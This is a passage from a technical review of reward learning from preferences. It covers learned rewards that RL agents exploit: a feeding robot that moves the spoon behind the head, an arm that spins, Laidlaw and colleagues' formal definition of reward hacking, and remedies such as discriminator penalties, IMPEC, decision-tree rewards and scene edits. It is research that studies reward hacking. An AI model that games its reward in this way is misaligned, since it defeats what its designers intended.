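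### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

All three tasks run in simulation. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it has to touch a spot on a person's arm, move the point of contact by a minimum distance and avoid pressing too hard.

Each task has a true reward. In Reacher, this is minus the distance from fingertip to target, minus a penalty for large torques. Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, then recorded runs in which it acted at random with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 at each step. More random actions make the runs worse, so the recordings range from expert to fully random. A program then compared runs by their true reward, so the labels contain no human error.

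The largest dataset has every possible pair of 324 runs, or $324 \times 323 / 2 = 52{,}326$ comparisons. Each run appears in 323 of them, so the dataset is less varied than 52,326 comparisons of separate runs would be. The reward model was a small neural network that received named quantities, such as joint angles and the gap between spoon and mouth, instead of images. Tien and colleagues tested it on 1,770 comparisons from 60 other runs. They then trained agents for a million steps on either the learned reward or the true reward, with three training runs for each.

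| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. This is odd because the learned reward correctly assigned a low score to a test run in which the arm folded without spinning.

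### Ruling out poor reinforcement learning

High test accuracy makes overfitting an unlikely explanation, but the agents could still have failed because the reinforcement learning went badly. Tien and colleagues tested this by using the learned reward to score agents trained on it and agents trained on the true reward. If training had failed to find good behaviour, the agents trained on the true reward should score higher. The agents trained on the learned reward scored higher in all three tasks, so poor training does not explain their failure. Their scores were 45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher, 277.2 against 124.0 in Feeding and 16.6 against 10.3 in Itch Scratching.

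An agent can also perform poorly even when the learned reward correctly ranks it below a better agent. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an agent trained on a reward learned from the largest dataset earned a true return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward still ranked the two correctly, scoring the first 191 and the second 816. Tien and colleagues attribute the first agent's low return mainly to the reinforcement learning.

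The comparison needs one policy known to be good, and the researchers could train one on the true reward. Where no true reward exists, a few careful human demonstrations could probably take the place of that policy.

### The spoon behind the head

The learned reward for Feeding had the signed-offset flaw described in the first section. It tracked the signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The three illustrative runs below have three steps each. Gaps are in units of 10 cm and are negative when the spoon is behind the head.

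| Run | Gap at each step | Total of minus the distance | Total of minus the signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the mouth | 2, 1, 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Stays in front | 2, 2, 2 | −6 | −6 |
| Goes behind the head | 2, 0, −2 | −4 | 0 |

Both rewards give the run that stops at the mouth 3 points more than the run that stays in front. Under either reward, the Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives a probability of 0.95 that a person prefers the run that stops at the mouth. Comparisons between spoons in front of the face cannot separate the two rewards, however many are made. But when the run that stops at the mouth is compared with the one that goes behind the head, the probability that a person prefers stopping at the mouth is 0.73 under the distance and 0.05 under the signed gap.

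The data lacked that last comparison. The expert approaches from the front, and an expert disturbed by random actions seldom ends up behind the head. A few such runs would help, but they would barely change the test accuracy. Each of the 60 test runs appears in 59 of the 1,770 comparisons, so a reward that ranked one run wrongly every time would lose at most 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

The Itch Scratching reward had a similar fault along one axis. It also gave too much weight to two of the arm's joints, and the agent turned the last section of the arm in circles near the itch.

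More data of the same kind helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. In the other two tasks, success stayed at or below 10%. Feeding also improved steadily with larger reward networks when the dataset was large. In a separate experiment on Feeding, a reward with access to all the relevant information led to 97.3% success. That reward's measured shift away from the training data, 4.7, is the same as the one reported for a larger network, so network size probably explains the improvement. If so, the signed gap was a shortcut that the data allowed, and a different network trained on the same data could avoid it.

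### Distractors and gradients

Many of the inputs don't affect the true reward. In Reacher, these distractors are the joints' angles and turning speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing them all greatly improved the resulting policy but raised test accuracy only slightly. The policy's performance fell almost linearly as more distractors remained.

Removing distractors did not help in Feeding because the error came from how the network used the gap between spoon and mouth, which is an input the reward needs. Someone who knows which inputs matter can therefore remove the distractors and still leave a positional cue in place.

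Gradient maps were more informative here than for images such as those of the maze, where the cheese and its usual corner share pixels. In Feeding, the gap is a separate input, and the sign of the gradient shows which way the reward favours moving the spoon. A correct reward should favour moving the spoon backwards until it reaches the mouth and forwards once it has passed the mouth, so the gradient should change sign at the mouth. The learned reward's gradient stayed nearly constant.

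Tien and colleagues extended the method of Michaud and colleagues by plotting both the gradient at every time step and how widely each input varied during the run. The second plot explained why the arm spun. The Reacher reward had only a slight positive gradient for joint speed, which came from a weak correlation in the training runs, but speed can grow very large. If the reward rises by 0.1 per unit of speed and the arm can gain 50 units, spinning adds 5 points per step. If the reward falls by 1 per unit of distance and the target is never more than 0.4 units away, reaching the target adds at most 0.4 points per step.

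Saliency can be hard to interpret even when the inputs are named. The Feeding reward receives the positions of the spoon and the head as well as the gap, and a network can compute the gap from those positions, so a small gradient on the gap input would not show that the reward ignores the gap. An experimenter who edits the state has to change all of these inputs together, moving the spoon from the front of the face to the back and recording whether the reward peaks at the mouth.

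### Off the training distribution

A policy trained on a misidentified reward learns to reach states where the reward is too high, which tend to be states the training data barely covered. To measure this shift, Tien and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell whether a state and action came from the reward's training data or from the new policy. The more easily the discriminator can tell them apart, the larger the estimated divergence. In Itch Scratching, the estimated divergence was 18.7 with distractors and 8.6 without.

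The shift also explains why a reward can look accurate on the training data but be less accurate on the states that policies visit. By the EPIC distance described earlier, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this pattern into a definition of reward hacking. Their proxy reward, which can be learned or written by hand, correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy earns. They prove that

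$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the new policy's gain over the base policy, each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy, and $r$ is the correlation. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions. With $r = 0.9$ and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is at least 0.63 standard deviations if $\chi^2 = 1$. If $\chi^2 = 10$, the bound is −0.42, which no longer rules out a loss. If the new policy goes where the base policy never goes, as with a spoon behind the head, there is no guarantee at all.

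As a remedy, Tien and colleagues penalised the agent for leaving the training data by subtracting the discriminator's estimate from the learned reward, but performance got worse. They had trained the discriminator beforehand and kept it fixed, which gave the agent a second flawed function to exploit.

Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining the discriminator alongside the policy, and this worked much better. In a simulator of insulin treatment with a hand-written proxy, the base policy's true return was −72.6 (in thousands). Optimising the proxy without a penalty gave −599.0, and the best penalty gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. They used the true return to choose the penalty's strength, although a range of strengths did well. This result doesn't show that the same penalty would repair the Feeding reward, and the method requires a base policy worth staying close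 to.

McKinney and colleagues reduced spurious rewards in their two-room gridworld by averaging five reward networks, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. Averaging works when the networks make different errors in unfamiliar states. If all five had learned the signed gap, their average would have the same fault.

### Noisy labels and missing information

Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect human judges, for instance by flipping 10% of the labels or by choosing the better run with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5% accuracy learned from less data. The Bradley-Terry errors affected fewer than 3% of the labels, and adding more comparisons with the same share of errors seemed to worsen the problem.

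Hiding relevant information was more damaging. When the inputs to the learned Feeding reward excluded the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. An agent that couldn't observe the food but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, presumably because it could infer from the reward when food had been lost. EPIC did reveal this problem on the training data, with a distance of 0.684 from the true reward, compared with 0.165 when the food was included.

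### Supplying what the comparisons lack

Later methods try to give the reward model more information than a choice between two runs contains. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) attached a reason to each comparison. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same colour in training. A standard image-based reward model for the picking task had 83.3% accuracy on scenes with the training colours and 16.7% after the researchers swapped them, so it was mostly relying on colour.

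Their method represents a run as a vector $\phi$ and the reason, "the cube is larger", as a vector $\psi$. It then isolates the part of $\phi$ that points along the reason,

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,$$

and trains the reward so that this part alone accounts for the preference. With two tasks in training, picking and pushing, accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose to 70.7%. A model that learned both tasks without reasons stayed at 16.7%. In a version with measurements in place of images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the models that lacked this constraint. The reasons came from a program, however, and real people may give vaguer ones. In Feeding, someone might say "because the spoon is closer to the mouth", which fits the signed gap just as well while every spoon is in front.

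Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, start from demonstrations and spoken preferences, such as "stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers in the state matter for the instruction, with $m_j = 1$ for a relevant number and 0 for an irrelevant one. Training then adds the penalty

$$\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\bigr|,$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise added to number $j$. This makes a state edit part of training, since the reward has to stay the same when an irrelevant input changes. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier ones that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data. It deals with distractors, but any sensible mask for Feeding would mark the gap as relevant and leave its sign error alone.

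Including the bad behaviour in a comparison addresses that error directly. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) optimise a policy for a flawed reward, then ask for preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy. In Feeding, this would mean comparing a run where the spoon is behind the head with one where it stops at or near the mouth. When a preference contradicts the reward, their method tends to lower the worse run's score and leave the better run's score unchanged. It needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, but the flawed rewards in their experiments were hand-written rather than learned.

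Adding new runs from the policy to the training data is not always enough to correct the learned reward. Tien and colleagues added 10 new runs in each of 50 rounds, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and updated the reward and the policy after each round. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward's test error stayed very low. Choosing comparisons more actively might work better.

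Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that current robot reward models have been trained on too little bad behaviour. On real robot runs, three such models agreed with human rankings in 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. Giving one model videos of failures with descriptions raised its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, while descriptions alone did little. The 2022 experiments suggest that the kind of bad behaviour also matters, because their data contained plenty of bad runs, including entirely random ones, but hardly any of the particular failure that the learned reward would favour.

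*CriticHack* gives a way to look for such failures before training. One of its tasks is to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar decoy cube beside it. The reward model Robometer, which scores camera images, gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube that was. When the decoy started in that position, training on Robometer's scores raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% of runs to 69%. When the target started there, wrong-cube stacks fell from 18% to none. Judged only by success rate, the same reward would have looked excellent in one layout and useless in the other.

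The researchers predicted both results from the untrained policy's runs. If a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, the best policy multiplies each run's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the run's reward. In the first layout, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. If every stack had its group's average score and $\beta$ were 0.1, the ratio of wrong to correct stacks would grow by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3.

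The check's prediction held in all nine studies. It requires someone to label and score between 120 and 512 runs, while a single training session has 5,040. However, it can only flag a failure that the initial policy already produces. If the spoon never goes behind the head before training, there is no such run to score.

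## Minigrid tasks where the goal is usually in one place

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, by Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), introduces Confusing Minigrid, a set of six gridworld tasks with misleading cues deliberately included in the training data. Like Tien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues study explicit reward models fitted to comparisons. The grids are small enough for an experimenter to list every possible goal position.

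In two of the tasks, the cue is a position. In Lava-Position, the agent has to cross a row of lava through a gap and reach a goal square. In Go to Door, each of the four walls has a door, and the agent has to stand next to the goal door. In 90% of training episodes, the goal is in its usual place, which is a particular square in Lava-Position and the upper wall in Go to Door. At test time it can be elsewhere.

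The other tasks use different cues. In Fetch, the agent has to pick up a key, and most keys in training are yellow. In the remaining three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. An expert walks straight to the goal and stops, so the water is calm when the expert succeeds, but stopping anywhere else would calm it too.

The reward model receives a short list of numbers, including the agent's position and the position of the goal or door. It can compare the two positions, or it can check the agent's position against a fixed value, which is simpler and usually right.

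The recordings come from three stages of an expert's training, from nearly random to fully trained. To imitate settings where failures can do serious harm, Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring runs to 10% of the data. Runs in which the agent goes to the usual square while the goal is elsewhere are among the most useful, but they score badly, so this limit makes them scarce. The data still contain some evidence against rewarding the usual position. If 90% of the recorded runs have the goal in its usual place, both runs in a random pair will have it there 81% of the time, so about 114 of 600 random comparisons would include at least one run with the goal elsewhere.

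### Ranking the most informative runs

Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), tries to get more out of such runs. It starts with some random comparisons and then repeats four steps:

1. It trains a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Drawing ten sets of weights gives ten candidate rewards.
2. It picks the recorded run whose rank would reveal most about which candidates are right.
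3. It inserts that run into a ranked list by asking a person to compare it with runs already there. The network's own prediction narrows down where to look, and runs of equal quality share a rank.
4. It derives the run's comparisons with everything else in the list and adds them to the training data.

For the second step, let $P_i(k)$ be the probability, under candidate reward $i$, that the run belongs at rank $k$, and let $\bar P(k)$ be the average over all $M$ candidates. The expected information is approximately

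$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k} P_i(k)\,\log\frac{P_i(k)}{\bar P(k)}.$$

Suppose there are only two candidates, one that rewards reaching the goal and one that rewards reaching the goal's usual square. If a run reaches a goal in an unusual place, the first candidate puts the run at the top of the list and the second puts it at the bottom, so its rank gives 1 bit of information, enough to tell which candidate is right. The rank gives no information when the goal is in its usual place, because both candidates put a run that reaches it at the top.

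Ranking also yields more comparisons per answer. Finding a run's place among 29 others by repeated halving takes about five questions, and its place shows how it compares with all 29. On Lava-Position, IMPEC's 600 questions produced 791 distinct comparisons, while standard preference learning got 594 from the same number. But one wrong answer can misplace a run and make many derived comparisons wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and kept the noise in their simulated answers low.

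### Better on average, with weak statistics

Chen and colleagues trained policies with PPO on each learned reward and measured the policies' true return. They also tested two methods that choose individual pairs without building a ranking. One maximises information, and the other, volume removal, is designed to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. The table gives means and standard deviations over five training runs. The last column is the p-value for IMPEC doing better than the standard method.

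| Task | Standard | Informative pairs | Volume removal | IMPEC | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava-Position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 4.66 ± 2.53 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.68 ± 0.71 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Fetch (colour) | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 9.93 ± 2.47 | 10.80 ± 1.51 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Empty (water) | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 14.66 ± 8.41 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
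| Dynamic Obstacles (water) | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 4.06 ± 6.03 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava (water) | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 9.75 ± 9.39 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |

IMPEC doubled the return on Lava-Position, the only task with a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is modest evidence, because six independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower about 6% of the time even if IMPEC had no effect on any task. Chen and colleagues themselves call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong".

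The standard deviations are large because the reward model learns the intended goal in some training runs and the cue in others, so the outcomes are close to all or nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with 25 training runs per method and counted policies with a return of 10 or less as failures. IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times (p = 0.082). Choosing informative pairs without ranking them also failed six times, so active choice alone gave no visible benefit. Ranking randomly chosen runs failed four times. These differences are too small to show which part of IMPEC matters.

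More data also helped the standard method. It still sometimes learned the wrong reward with 900 comparisons, and its results became as consistent as IMPEC's only with 1,500. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only the 150 random pairs IMPEC started with. IMPEC used 300 comparisons in total, so the standard method took five times as much human effort.

Every method failed on Go to Door, and we can't tell why from the returns. A policy that always went to the upper door would be right in about a quarter of test episodes, which would fit the low, consistent scores, but a policy that had learned very little could also score badly. It would help to use the learned reward to score a policy trained on the true reward, as Tien and colleagues did. An even more direct test would be to take a state where the agent is beside the upper door, change the numbers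 that give the goal door's position, and see whether the predicted reward falls.

### When no recording separates the goal from its place

IMPEC can only choose among runs already in the dataset. If the goal had been in its usual place in every training episode, instead of 90% of them, both candidate rewards would fit every run equally well, as in the mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. Even a perfect ranking of the entire dataset would not rule out either candidate.

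The selection step would not reveal this, because it measures disagreement only on recorded runs. The ten sampled networks might disagree widely about a goal in another corner without affecting which run IMPEC picks. Someone would have to supply new runs, for example by using an algorithm that generates levels with the goal moved.

Even when suitable comparisons exist, people also need to notice what distinguishes them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot asks about features of the task that earlier teaching covered poorly, and explains with each question what to look at. In simulation, targeting the questions did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when questions were few. In a user study, targeting and explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. In Hwang and colleagues' approach, by contrast,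 the person gives the reasons.

### A policy that can be read

Another way to find a positional cue is to use a model simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains such a model, though it is a policy trained on the true reward rather than a reward model. The policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Each test checks whether a certain object is on a certain square of the agent's 3 × 3 view.

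Marton trained the tree with PPO on DistShift, a Minigrid level in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The tree solved the level, but its tests only made the agent avoid lava and keep an empty square on its left, which led it along the wall. The tree had no general rule for reaching the goal, and when Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), where the case study first appeared, gives an example in which the goal was directly to the agent's left, but the agent walked past it and stopped at the lava.

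Training on random goal placements fixed the policy in the layouts shown. The new tree first checks whether the goal is immediately to the left, and if so, the agent turns left. It then does the same check for the right. The 2024 paper prints the whole tree as a short program, so readers can also look for faults that no test run has revealed. In one branch, when a wall is two squares ahead, the goal is diagonally ahead to the right and there is no lava on the right, the agent moves forward without checking for lava directly in front of it. This matters only if the level generator can produce that layout with lava directly ahead.

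A saliency map could have highlighted the square on the original agent's left, but not shown that the agent acted to keep it empty. The map also describes one state at a time, whereas a tree covers all of them. If none of the tree's tests refers to the goal, the goal cannot affect the action in any state. The reader still has to know the level well enough to see that keeping an empty square on the left leads to the top right corner.

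A readable tree can perform worse than a neural network. On DistShift the tree scored 0.939 and a neural network 0.951, but in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the tree scored −57 and the network 241. Training a network first and then fitting a tree to its behaviour doesn't reliably prevent this loss in performance. On one lava task, networks averaged 0.760 and five-level trees made this way averaged 0.458.

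### Decision trees as rewards

The same idea works for reward models. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) fitted a tree with three tests to comparisons in CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. The true reward is 1 while the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. The training runs came from a random policy, which usually drops the pole long before the cart reaches the 2.4-unit limit.

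The tree takes only two inputs, so Kalra and Brown could plot each test over all combinations of cart position and pole angle. The tests depended mostly on the angle, and none had a boundary at the 2.4-unit limit. The learned reward therefore leaves out a position that matters, which is the reverse of relying on a positional cue. Policies trained on it scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting point but only 7.7 when the cart started near the limit, where policies trained on the true reward scored 172.0. Policies trained on a neural-network reward had the same problem, scoring 20.7, but the problem was visible before policy training only in the tree.

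In Breakout, Kalra and Brown's tree rewarded screens with more bricks missing rather than the moment when the ball hits a brick. Bricks disappear as the game goes on, so the number missing indicates how far the game has progressed. This cue was harder to find because each test in the tree was itself a small image-processing network. Kalra and Brown had to compare the screens that a test sent most strongly one way or the other and guess what distinguished them, much as one interprets a saliency map. The best tree reward led to a typical score of 29.3, compared with 48.9 for a neural-network reward. That tree also averaged the outputs of all its branches, so nobody could trace a reward to a single path.

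Reading a learned reward can help people decide which comparison to ask for next. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for simulated aircraft, including one for following another plane at a distance of 20 while staying above an altitude of 50. The learned tree had 17 possible outputs and included the altitude limit, but the smallest distance in any of its tests was 43.3. They suggest that the data had too few comparisons between closer distances, and that active questioning might find them. On this task, policies trained on tree rewards typically fell short of those trained on the true reward by 4% of the gap between the true-reward policies and random behaviour, while policies trained on neural-network rewards did not fall short.

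Trees of this kind have a disadvantage in tasks like Lava-Position because each test compares one number with a fixed threshold. A tree needs at most four tests to check whether the agent is on the usual square. To check whether the agent is on the goal, it needs separate branches for every place the goal could be, unless the designer provides the distance between agent and goal as an input. Keeping the tree small enough to read therefore makes it more likely to reward reaching the usual square than reaching the goal.

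A reward written as code can compare two positions in one line. *GRACE*, which writes rewards in Python, needed eight expert runs per task to separate successful states from others in 20 gridworld tasks. It scales poorly to inputs such as pixels. But in Lava-Position's training data, a program that checked only for the usual square would also be right in most episodes, so someone would still have to read the code to find out which position it checks.

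## Moving objects in the scene to show what a reward depends on

If a robot's reward might depend on where an object usually is, a person can move the object. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, use such moves as training data. Their method, FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces), learns one feature of an explicit reward, such as how close the robot's hand is to a laptop. They compare the learned feature with the true one and do not train a policy on it.

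FERRET builds on FERL, a method Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). In their main example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. If the robot's existing features can't explain the push, the robot prompts the person for "feature traces". To give one, the person places the arm where the missing feature is strong, such as above the laptop, and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable.

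A neural network then learns the feature from pairs of states, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Each state in a trace should score higher than every later one, while the starting points of different traces should score about the same, and so should the end points. Traces in these experiments averaged 39 states, and ten traces of that length give 7,410 comparisons within traces and 90 between them. The robot adds the new feature to its reward and uses the original push to work out how much weight to give it.

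### One drag, several explanations

These thousands of comparisons may still leave the feature ambiguous. Suppose everything lies on a line, with the edge of the table at 0 cm. The laptop is at 50 cm with the arm above it, and a cup is at 60 cm. The table below shows how two corrections would change the arm's distance, in centimetres, from four things.

| Distance from the arm to | At first | Arm dragged to 20 cm | Laptop moved to 80 cm |
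|---|---|---|---|
| the laptop | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| the cup | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| the table edge | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| the laptop's original place | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Dragging the arm changes all four distances, so any of them could explain the correction. Further drags in other directions would rule out the table edge and perhaps the cup. But the laptop stays in its original place wherever the arm goes, so no number of drags can show whether the correction depends on the distance to the laptop or to that place.

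Ngui and colleagues have the robot repeat one movement while a person edits the scene until that movement becomes acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path stay the same, so only the moved object can explain why the movement became acceptable. They collect these edits in extended reality, where a virtual arm can hover over a laptop without endangering it. The person can also change an object's attributes, for instance by swapping a full cup for an empty one.

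A scene edit is better at showing which object matters than why it matters. Moving the laptop to 80 cm also increases its distance from the cup, from 10 to 20 cm. The person may have wanted to keep either the arm or the cup away from the laptop. Ngui and colleagues say that no movement of the arm could express the preference about the cup, but they did not test whether their models could learn it.

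### What the models receive

FERL's network takes as input the absolute coordinates of the robot's joints and of the objects, which came to 27 numbers in the original experiments. Bobu and colleagues also wanted to include the orientation of the robot's hand, but spurious correlations among the inputs made it surprisingly difficult to train on both positions and orientations. They show results for networks trained on only one or the other.

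FERRET's relational model receives a separate description $r_o$ of each object $o$. It contains the position of the robot's hand relative to the object, the distance to the object's centre and outline, the object's type, attributes such as "open" or "fragile", and the attributes of anything the robot is carrying. Moving the laptop 30 cm to the right therefore changes the laptop's description in the same way as moving the hand 30 cm to the left, and the model can learn the same feature from either kind of trace.

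One small network $g$ scores each object, and the model combines the scores:

$$\phi = \text{softplus}\Big(\tau \log \sum_{o} e^{\,g(r_o)/\tau}\Big), \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

The sum acts as a soft maximum. For example, scores of 2 and 0 combine to about 2.01, so being close to just one of the objects to be avoided is enough for a high value. Softplus, a smooth function, keeps the result positive, and a final step rescales it to between 0 and 1.

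Two other models are graph neural networks, which receive the scene as a set of points connected by lines. The points are the robot's hand and each object's centre and corners, and each line gives the relative position of its two ends. Each network passes information along the lines and takes the feature's value from the hand's point. Unlike the relational model, these networks can represent relations between objects, such as an open cup standing next to a laptop.

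In the version called Graph, distant and large objects can dominate the input, and position relative to the table could substitute for absolute position. SoftGraph reduces this risk by dividing each relative position by the distance plus a constant. If the constant were 20 cm, an object 10 cm away would have an input of size 0.33, and an object 2 m away, 20 times as far, would have an input of size 0.91.

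### A laptop beside a cup

In a first test, with no cup beside the laptop, all the models trained on robot traces learned to avoid the laptop, although Graph needed more data. When trained on scene edits instead, only the relational model learned much the same feature as it had from the traces. The graph models marked too wide an area as bad, and FERL gave higher values only in small regions directly over the laptop.

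The main test added a cup, which the robot did not need to avoid, next to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues trained the models on either robot traces or scene edits, then moved the laptop and mapped each learned feature. After training on robot traces, every model gave high values around the original positions of the laptop and cup. After training on edits that moved the laptop away, the relational model came close to the true feature. The graph models again marked too wide an area, and FERL failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

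The relational model receives no absolute coordinates, so it cannot memorise a place. Its error after robot traces must therefore come from responding to some other object, most likely the cup. The table is another possibility, since it does not move and the hand's position relative to it reveals the hand's absolute position. Moving the cup as well would help separate these explanations, because high values that depended on the cup would move with it.

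Ngui and colleagues attribute FERL's failure to missing information about the scene. But given the absolute positions of the hand and the laptop, a network could calculate a feature like the distance between them. FERL also did well when Bobu and colleagues tested it on a laptop position that was not in its training traces. Its failure here may therefore have more to do with how easily a network learns to compare two positions from a few traces.

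A third test used robot traces instead of scene edits. The robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its input does not include whether the cup is open. The graph models had almost no error with a closed cup, where the correct feature is zero everywhere, so they may be better at learning preferences that depend on an attribute.

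The evidence is preliminary. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and used five random seeds for each number of traces. They knew the true feature and could choose edits that isolated it, whereas someone at a real table might move the laptop and the cup together. They plan a user study but have not run one. FERL included a small user study, in which 12 people with technical backgrounds taught features to a simulated robot. The features they taught were much closer to an expert's than to random ones, but the researchers had told them which features to teach, so the study did not show whether people can identify the missing feature themselves.

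### Letting the robot choose the scene

The robot can also pick the scene. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a robot keeps a range of plausible rewards and searches possible rearrangements of the scene for ones where those rewards would lead to different movements. It then shows a person two movements in the most informative scene and asks which is better. Kleine Buening and colleagues had proposed choosing environments for demonstrations, and *CRED* extends that idea to preference comparisons.

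Tung and colleagues tested CRED with 25 people, who answered six questions per task. In one task, a robot carried coffee across a cluttered table, and participants were told to prefer paths that avoided electronics. The median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random movements in random scenes and 0.51 for a method that kept the scene fixed. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. In a delivery task, CRED's correlation was 0.78, significantly higher than the 0.57 and 0.38 of the other methods.

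CRED's reward in the coffee task is a weighted sum of the path's length and how often the path crosses each kind of object. It has no input for absolute position, so the designers had ruled out a reward based on absolute position before the robot asked any questions.

### Edits that leave the goal satisfied

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, ask which changes to a scene leave the goal satisfied. Suppose someone demonstrates a task once by moving a triangle between a circle and a square. The goal might be to put the triangle between the other two shapes, close to both of them, or close to the square alone. All three goals fit the demonstration, but they lead to different arrangements when the objects start elsewhere.

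GEM (Graph-based Equivalence Mappings) learns an explicit reward built from pairs of objects. A neural network scores each pair from the two objects' descriptions, including their positions, and the reward is the average score of the pairs that matter. For each pair, GEM considers two possible equivalences. If only the distance between the objects matters, one can rotate around the other without changing the reward. If only the direction matters, the distance can change without affecting the reward. Three objects allow 124 combinations of relevant pairs and equivalences, and four allow 15,624.

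GEM searches these combinations by asking questions:

1. It learns an initial reward from the demonstration, with every pair included.
2. It proposes one change, such as dropping a pair or assuming an equivalence, and retrains the reward. An assumed equivalence turns each known example into many more, because GEM can rotate objects by random angles or multiply distances by random factors from 0.1 to 10 and keep the same reward.
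3. It rearranges the objects into a state that the new reward rates highly and the old one does not, by maximising $R_{\text{new}} - 0.2\,R_{\text{old}}$, and asks whether the goal is still satisfied.
4. If the answer is yes, it keeps the new reward. If not, it returns to the old one and stores the state as a bad example.

In eight simulated tasks, a program answered GEM's questions. The initial reward failed in new layouts, and GEM's questions greatly improved it. For a ninth task, three people each answered 30 questions for GEM and 30 for an earlier method, ReQueST. GEM did much better in the new layout. It correctly learned that only the two circles mattered and that one could rotate around the other. Each question took about a minute because GEM had to retrain.

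GEM assumes that absolute coordinates never matter, and during training it shifts all the objects together by a random amount. This keeps the learned reward from depending on a fixed place, but it also means no question tests whether the place was part of the goal. The assumption suits setting out cutlery on any table, but it would be wrong for putting a vase in the middle of a room, unless the room's walls were among the objects.

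### Keeping the scene and changing the behaviour

The counterfactual trajectories of Wehner and colleagues, the pairs of diverging runs described earlier, explain a learned reward that is already fixed. An algorithm chooses each pair by a weighted sum of six criteria:

- a large difference in reward
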